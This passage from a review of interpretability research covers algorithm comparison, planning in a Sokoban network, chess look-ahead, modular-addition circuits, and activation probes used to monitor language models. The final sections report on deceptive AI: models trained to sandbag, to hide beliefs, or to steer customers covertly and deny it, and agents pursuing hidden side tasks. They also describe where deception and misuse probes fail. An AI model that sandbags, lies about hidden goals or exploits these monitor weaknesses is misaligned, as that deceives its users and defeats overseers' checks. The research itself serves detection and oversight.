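Learning speed can still mislead in the same way as a probe. A new output attached to the first layer of the four-bit network can learn D1 from the idle units as quickly as it learns B1, which would suggest that the network is equally prepared for M and R. Retraining the existing later layers would be more informative, because they already combine h1 with h2 but ignore the idle units.

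### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to specify it. They make variants of each network by altering only components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the variants should keep the original's algorithm. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its original or to those of the other network, where "closer" means easier to convert by a linear transformation. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if variants are always closer to their own original and 1 if the comparisons don't distinguish the two networks.

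They tried this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

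Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes share one circuit for the task of naming the recipient, while GPT-2 Small and Medium share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B. Sun and Toneva could not explain some exceptions, including a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium.

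The method requires knowing which components don't matter, and for the language models this knowledge came from previously published circuits. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice among them could change the variants and therefore the score. The method also measures similarity with linear transformations, which again assumes that networks encode the relevant information linearly.

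## Working out the algorithm from the weights: planning and modular addition

The weights of a trained network determine its output on every input, including untested ones. In the four-bit network, the weights leading out of the idle units are zero, which is enough to show that nothing uses D1. Most trained networks have too many weights to read this way, so researchers usually start with behaviour and probes, which suggest what to look for in the weights.

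Between 2019 and 2025, researchers took one kind of network through all of these stages. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a walled grid onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

### Extra thinking time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network received rewards for placing boxes on targets and for finishing levels, but it had no built-in model of the game and no procedure for trying out moves in advance.

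The network has three recurrent layers and runs all of them three times before each move. A layer's activation consists of 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Each update computes the number at a square from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The weights leading from one channel to another are called a kernel.

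Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge planning by its effects on behaviour instead of its mechanism. The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, and it handled levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four. They also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to give it more computation before the board changed. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

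Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that six extra thinking steps raise the network's success rate by 4.7%. This is presumably 4.7 percentage points, not a relative increase, because they measure the effect of thinking time by subtracting one success rate from another.

The gain from extra time does not show that the network was working on a plan, because extra time would help any calculation that takes several rounds to settle. But Taufeeque and colleagues found further signs that the network needs the time. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and leaves the board unchanged. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When they replaced a circle with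 the same number of steps standing still, the agent's next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels.

### A plan that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict what the agent would later do at each square. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never" if it would not do so again. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

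Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, yet it was far more accurate than a probe on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares made the raw-board probe much more accurate but hardly improved the probe on the network, so the network stores information about each square at that square's position. The network probes' predictions became steadily more accurate during 15 extra rounds of computation before the first move.

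To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in percent. The control used random vectors of similar length.

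| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | Probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Results with random vectors varied widely from one set to another, but the probe's vectors did much better on average. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the intervention also changed the predicted route on squares where they had added nothing, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan around the change.

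Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study used similar probes on harder, standard levels. The probes for boxes could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. To measure the probes' causal effect, the researchers changed the activation so that the probe would output a different direction, and counted how often the agent followed it. The "best case" counts an intervention as successful if the agent follows any of the alternative directions without pushing a box into an obvious dead end.

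| Probe | Prediction score (F1, %) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |

The agent's own direction was fairly easy to decode from the network, but changing that representation had little effect. The evidence for a plan that guides behaviour therefore comes mainly from the results for the boxes.

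These results show that the network forms a plan, but not how it does so. Bush and colleagues examined pictures of the probes' predictions at successive moments. Several paths at a time seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to change course when a route was blocked. The researchers thought this strongly resembled bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both ends until the paths meet.

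Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, though with low confidence. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They could not find a probe for the value of each plan. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. However, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the value is absent, and a network could search in a different order from the standard program. Later analysis of the weights suggested another explanation for the failure to find the value.

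### Path channels and extension kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) classifies 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, based on individual inspection of all 96. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes that will happen at different times from the same square.

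They tested this classification by erasing what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

Setting path channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than using the earlier probes. For the agent's direction, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers concluded that the probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is another example of the problem of correlated properties, but here the researchers could use the weights to identify the channels the network uses to plan.

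Kernels between path channels lengthen a path by one square at a time. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5. The agent has to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network first marks the square with the box and the square just before the target:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
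| First marks in "box right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one extension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forward kernel copies the mark on square 1 to square 2, because a box pushed right from square 1 arrives there. The backward kernel copies the mark on square 4 to square 3, because a push from square 3 would move the box to square 4. A negative signal from the target stops the path from continuing beyond it. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which allows a path to turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight when they can.

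The same kernels can remove a path. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the kernels spread these back along a path that has run into a wall. As the path weakens, an alternative can grow in its place. To test this, the researchers found cases in which a planned step faded after the number at a neighbouring square became negative, and they made that number positive. This kept the planned step from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative numbers in the short-term channels.

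When two paths lead from the same square in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good paths, a slight initial advantage for one grew until the other disappeared. After the researchers set the kernels connecting the two channels to zero, both paths remained active.

The weights also helped researchers predict and correct failures on unfamiliar levels. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues had already run its recurrent layers on larger ones in 2024. It failed on long zigzag levels because the marks faded as the path grew. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the largest solvable zigzag from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25, though larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. This improvement is stronger evidence for the account of the kernels than another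 success on familiar levels would be.

### How this differs from textbook search

A standard search program called A* keeps a list of positions it has reached. It repeatedly extends the one with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The Sokoban network has approximate counterparts to the parts of this algorithm, but they work differently:

| Part of the search | A* | Sokoban network |
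|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A list of positions | Planned pushes marked on the board |
| How it predicts moves | The rules of the game | Kernels that extend a path by one square |
| What it explores next | The position with the lowest estimated total | Many path segments at once |
| How it chooses | The length of the path | Competition between activation strengths |

The network does not appear to compare the lengths of complete paths. In one test, the researchers gave it two partly finished paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path because straight extension made it stronger. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

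The network therefore usually takes short paths, because they connect first. If it uses a path's strength instead of a separate estimate of the path's value, that may explain why the 2024 study could not find such an estimate. The network lost 0.1 points of reward for each step during training, but the strengths in its path channels do not represent that penalty.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they had trained from different random starting weights. Most of these networks also had the competition between directions. But even for the main network, the account leaves 21 channels unlabelled. It also does not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an apparently irrelevant wall can change the chosen plan.

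### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token and assigns a probability to every legal move. It had learned to reproduce the results of searches guided by an earlier network, but nothing in its design requires it to consider future moves.

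Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that were hard to solve by recognising familiar patterns. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. For each position, they altered the board slightly so that the weaker network's answer hardly changed but the stronger one's changed a lot. They then copied the activation for one square at a time from the altered board into a run on the original.

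The square where the third move (the player's second, counting both sides' moves) would end was unusually important. Replacing its activation at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing the activation of even the most important square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

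Part of this information travels through a single attention head. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one attention weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. This lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights instead had a much smaller effect.

A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy on puzzles that had a single best line and that the network had solved, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The probe received the first move from the network's output and used pairs of squares in the same way as the attention head.

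Another experiment counts against the alternative explanation that the network just marks the third move's destination as a weak or dangerous square, without working out what a piece could do there. Some of the network's attention heads follow the legal moves of particular pieces, such as rooks. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the destination square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log-odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

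These tests concern one sequence of moves. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several sequences, which they would call search, and did not work out the full mechanism from the weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports look-ahead of up to seven moves and some evidence that the network considers alternative sequences.

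Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network would choose if they skipped its later layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. On these puzzles, Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results with smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

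In these puzzles, the network usually rejected a sacrifice or other forcing move in favour of a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at a late layer to reduce the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Look-ahead had raised the probability of the right move, but a preference for safe play had outweighed it. Predicting the network's move therefore requires knowing both influences and how later layers combine them.

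### Why researchers look for search

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They worried that this goal might differ from the one its designers trained it for. The two goals could lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour in a new situation. If a network chooses between plans by scoring them, finding the score might reveal the goal before that happens.

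Taufeeque and colleagues describe their Sokoban network as a mesa-optimiser. The path channels and the competition between them are evidence that it forms and selects plans. The researchers interpret the strength of a path as something like its value, and note that this value ignores the reward's penalty for each step, a difference they consider benign. The value only guides a box around obstacles towards a target, so it is a much narrower goal than those that cause most concern.

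Whether the network qualifies also depends on the definition of search. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The 2024 Sokoban study also requires the agent to generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The mechanism described in 2025 meets most of these conditions, but whether the strength of a path counts as a prediction of its outcome is debatable.

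There may be no sharp boundary between planning and applying learned rules. An algorithm can find a shortest route by spreading marks outwards from a target through open squares, without listing complete plans. A large enough collection of rules for common wall patterns could choose the same moves on most levels. A network could also do something in between, applying rules to short stretches of a path and extending the rest step by step. The label matters mainly for predicting new behaviour. For example, someone who expects the Sokoban network to behave like A* would wrongly predict that it chooses the shorter of the two partly finished paths.

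### Addition on a circle

Modular addition has a precise definition, which makes it easier to say which algorithm a network runs. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as with the hours on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed small transformers that had learned this task. With p = 113, there are only 12,769 possible input pairs, so one can test the network on all of them.

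The algorithm converts addition to rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b in the same way. It then combines them with the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

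This score is highest when c is the correct remainder. With a single frequency, though, the best wrong answer scores almost as well (about 0.9985, compared with 1 for the correct answer, when p = 113). The network adds up the scores for several frequencies, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in both the activations and the weights. They confirmed the algorithm by deleting particular frequencies and measuring the effect on the network's performance. They also used the algorithm to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. The trigonometric mechanism had been developing gradually before then, which the network's answers to new inputs alone would not have shown. The sudden improvement came as the network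 removed its memorised answers.

### Two ways to use the circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that similar networks can learn a different method for the same task. Its name for the method above is the Clock algorithm. The alternative, the Pizza algorithm, also begins by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the average of the two points:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

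On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and the average of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both sums are 6 on the clock, so opposite directions from the centre stand for the same answer. The network therefore has to double the angle. The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the two algorithms distinguishable. If a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, and that frequency gives the Pizza algorithm little information. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, but it has to multiply the inputs together, whereas the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

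Probes for the starting circles would succeed on both kinds of network, and probes for the angle of the final sum probably would too. So the scores, and the operations between the starting circles and the final sum, are better evidence of which algorithm a network uses. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the original Pizza analysis checked the doubling step by listing the outputs for all possible inputs, without explaining how the network computes them. The 2024 paper explains that step as a form of numerical integration, in which many units together approximate the area under a curve.

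*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both implement one more general algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how several remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and the frequencies together single one out. Even if this is right, Clock and Pizza still differ at a more detailed level, because they combine their inputs differently and have different weaknesses.

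### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a reversible way of combining its elements. Another is the set of rearrangements of five objects, which are combined by carrying out one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that small networks use the same general algorithm for different groups. In this algorithm, the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. If the matrices are rotations, this is the Clock algorithm.

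Dashiell Stander and colleagues disputed this account for rearrangements. They described the networks in terms of cosets. An example of a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. A network can work out where one object ends up and rule out every answer that puts it elsewhere. Repeating this for other objects leaves only the right answer, without multiplying matrices.

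The two accounts are hard to tell apart partly because the entries of suitable matrices can also express which coset an element belongs to, so finding those entries in the weights fits both. To decide between them, researchers have to show how the network combines the entries for a and b. The general algorithm in the 2025 paper is partly an attempt to find what such accounts have in common.

The choice of mathematical description can also hide an algorithm. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple pattern by using waves suited to multiplication instead of addition. For a prime p, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number g, so

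gˣ · gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ.

With p = 7 and g = 3, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4. The product 2 × 4 therefore leaves the same remainder as 3⁶, which is 1. The network converts numbers to exponents and adds the exponents on a circle. Earlier researchers had studied the same kind of computation in a form that made it appear dense and irregular.

### How far weight analysis reaches

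A complete account is practical for modular addition because the network is small, the task is exactly defined, and researchers can test every input. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, but researchers had to inspect 96 channels by hand and still could not explain parts of it. Their automatic method for finding path channels had an F1 score of 73.7% on the main network, measured against their own labels for the box and agent channels.

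Language models are much larger. In Llama, the 28 neurons that helped to add months were among about 14,000 in one layer's MLP. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku cover particular prompts and rely on measured effects, not on a general analysis of its weights.

Researchers were still finding new results about modular multiplication in 2026. For the chess network, they could identify squares, attention weights and preferences that affect a move, but could not describe precisely how the look-ahead works or how the network implements its preference for safety. Analyzing larger networks this way would require better automatic methods, because the number of components grows much faster than the number people can inspect.

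## Probes as monitors: when prediction is enough

Companies that run large language models want to know when a user asks for help with an attack or when the model lies. A probe can help with this even though nobody can yet explain from the weights how these models produce their text. It reads the activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The probe has to be accurate on the cases it will be used on, but whether the model uses the information the probe reads matters less. Even the idle units of the four-bit network would make a perfect monitor for someone who only needs to know whether the first and third bits are equal.

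### Screening requests to Gemini

Google runs probes of this kind on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to run every prompt through a second language model, which can double the cost of the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

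A prompt can contain a million tokens, and the probe has to turn all their activations into one score. The simplest design scores each token with a linear probe and takes the average. Suppose 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 belong to a request for an attack and score 10, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which activations should count most, but in a very long prompt the small weights on harmless tokens still add up. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected passes each activation through a small non-linear network, then computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens. It keeps the highest of these averages, so one suspicious passage is enough to raise the score.

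They trained the probes in the table on about 3,200 prompts, none of them very long. The figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Attacks missed: short prompts | Attacks missed: very long prompts | Attacks missed: several turns | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
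| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Nobody could have predicted from the linear probe's results on short prompts that it would miss nearly every attack in a long one. A probe that keeps only the highest-scoring token, instead of a run of ten, can raise too many false alarms. One such probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

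Kramár and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their occasional claim that their probes outperform language models. Their selected probe has a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with wide margins of error. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The probe does beat the smaller Flash Lite.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a rate of 0.7% produces about 70 false alarms for every attack. Google's researchers therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash classifies only those with a middling score. The cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error again overlap. The main tests cover one kind of misuse and only what users write, not the model's replies.

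### What the monitors read

Studies of monitors often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. At each threshold, a probe has a rate of correct alarms and a rate of false alarms, and the ROC curve plots the first against the second. The area under the curve is how often a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Mehrafarin and Konstas used this measure for their chain-of-thought probes. Suppose three deceptive transcripts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive transcript scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

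*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the text itself reveals the behaviour, for example because a system prompt tells the model to underperform or because the model mentions the behaviour in its chain of thought. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. Researchers routinely apply this kind of filtering when they test monitors that read only text.

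The drop means that much of the probes' accuracy came from activations that reflected the telltale text, not from a separate internal sign of the behaviour. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. As with any failed probe, this doesn't prove that the activations contained no sign of the behaviour. The models may also have learned to give wrong answers by reflex, in which case there may be no internal record of holding back.

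A probe used as a monitor can rely on cues in the text if those cues will also be present when the monitor is in use. For example, an instruction to underperform is worth flagging even if the probe only detects its wording. But a program that reads the transcript could find the instruction too, so the probe's only advantage would be that it takes less compute. A probe that relies on the text also offers little protection when a model hides what it is doing, which is when people most want to look inside it.

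*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5, but this one ranked harmless requests above malicious ones in more than 90% of pairs, so it was still responding to something in the remaining text.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar lies

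An early study, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, trained about 1,500 probes on the language model Llama-2-13B, using 18 datasets of true and false answers, and tested each probe on the other datasets. From the middle layers on, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the new dataset. The paper took this as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model.

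In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception, using runs in which Llama was told to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on scenarios such as concealing insider trading, with a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of neutral chats. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work. They could reproduce the reported detection rate of 96% on role-playing scenarios only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. With the corrected threshold, the rate was 73.2%.

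*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer for the user's. It was similar when the user had asked the model to play a dishonest person and so expected false statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction existed, although training on a single dataset had not found it.

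Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost exactly from the probes' directions. If w_A is the direction of a probe trained elsewhere, w_B that of a probe trained on the new kind of data, and Σ the covariance of the new activations, the predictor is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, whereas the ordinary angle between the probes' directions accounted for 56%. The angle also counts differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and these have little effect on the scores.

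A deception probe's performance depends heavily on the instructions used in training. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers, and the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance. On ten deception datasets, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.69 and the best single alternative gave 0.72. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, so 0.80 is closer to an upper limit. Probes trained on part of the test dataset itself scored at least 0.99 on nine of the ten. A near-perfect score on held-out data from one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of performance on another. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception concerns them and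 train a probe for it.

One reason probes transfer poorly is that they can detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. Language models learn both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so a probe for one may partly detect the other. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with questions such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tested had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually rated the false answer as more truthful. The exception had its direction reversed from the start, and ranked answers backwards on another test.

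Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which following the instruction means giving a false answer. The new probe scored 1.0 on this test, as expected. It also scored 0.976 on true and false replies to questions put to characters such as a flat-earther, a test they had not copied into the training data. They expect that other misleading correlations remain.

### Models trained to lie

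All these probes were tested on lies that models had been prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only replies in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. The 2025 type of probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" scored 0.81 and 0.65.

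Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. They ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but a threshold set using ordinary chats was wrong for these models.

The most favourable results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 types and trained larger probes that can combine several layers and many tokens. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents that had a hidden task alongside their official one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe AUROC on one set of tasks was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving with more training data.

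The comparison probably favours the probes, because the activations could reflect the agent's instructions, which the text monitors could not see. But the probes also had to distinguish steps before the agent began its hidden task from steps after it, and the instructions alone would not help with that.

In another experiment, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie from the other, so the visible text could not distinguish them. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, and scores across eight such models ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. Probes can therefore pick up more than the visible text, at least after varied training. However, a simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

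### Catching deception and explaining it

Anyone with the transcripts, labels and scores can check by counting whether a probe like this fires on most deceptive transcripts in the test set. But that count is hardly evidence that the model is running a procedure for deceiving, which is an algorithm claim.

Testing the second claim first requires better labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish deception intended to change someone's beliefs from deception by reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. Watching how the dog behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical can help show which. Language models are harder to label, because a model that says something false may be playing a part, or the prompt may have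 changed what it believes.

Researchers would then have to specify the algorithm. It might have one variable for what the model represents as true, another for what the user already knows, and a rule that picks the reply most likely to leave the user with a false belief. A rival algorithm might deny everything whenever a certain topic comes up. Both could produce every denial in the test set. To tell them apart, researchers could look for the part of the activations that represents what the user knows, and swap in its value from a conversation in which the user has already seen the evidence. The swap should change the reply if the model uses the first algorithm, but not if it uses the second. Researchers would still need to take the usual precautions for swaps, including tests on new kinds of conversation.

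The probe's own direction may be of little help in this search. Deletion experiments have shown that a truth probe can mix features the model uses with others it doesn't. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along their general truth direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along most directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. They suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

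A monitor only needs a reliable sign of the behaviour it is meant to catch. Smith and colleagues compare it with questioning people, which works to some extent because liars tend to be stressed, even though people can lie without being stressed. Cooney and colleagues call this use of probes the "weak hope", in which an alarm prompts a closer look by other means and is useful even if the probe detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. Their "strong hope" is to support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence, which they judge to be well out of reach of current methods.

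The difference matters most when a probe raises no alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials made to free users. The researchers suggest that with free users the model may not, in any useful sense, believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would therefore probably see no alarm, even though the model misleads enterprise customers.

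## Words that mean different things: probe, represent, mechanistic, algorithm

Saying that a probe "found deception" in a model may mean that the probe flagged deceptive transcripts, or that the model runs a procedure for deceiving. These claims need different evidence, and much of the field's vocabulary is ambiguous in the same way. The same tool can also have several names.

### Probe

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a paper on the history and vocabulary of the field, uses "probe" both for classifiers trained on labelled activations and for sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels. So "a probe found a deception feature" could mean that researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples of deception, in which case the classifier may have learned a correlated property instead. It could also mean that someone interpreted an autoencoder's feature as standing for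 deception, and that interpretation may be wrong.

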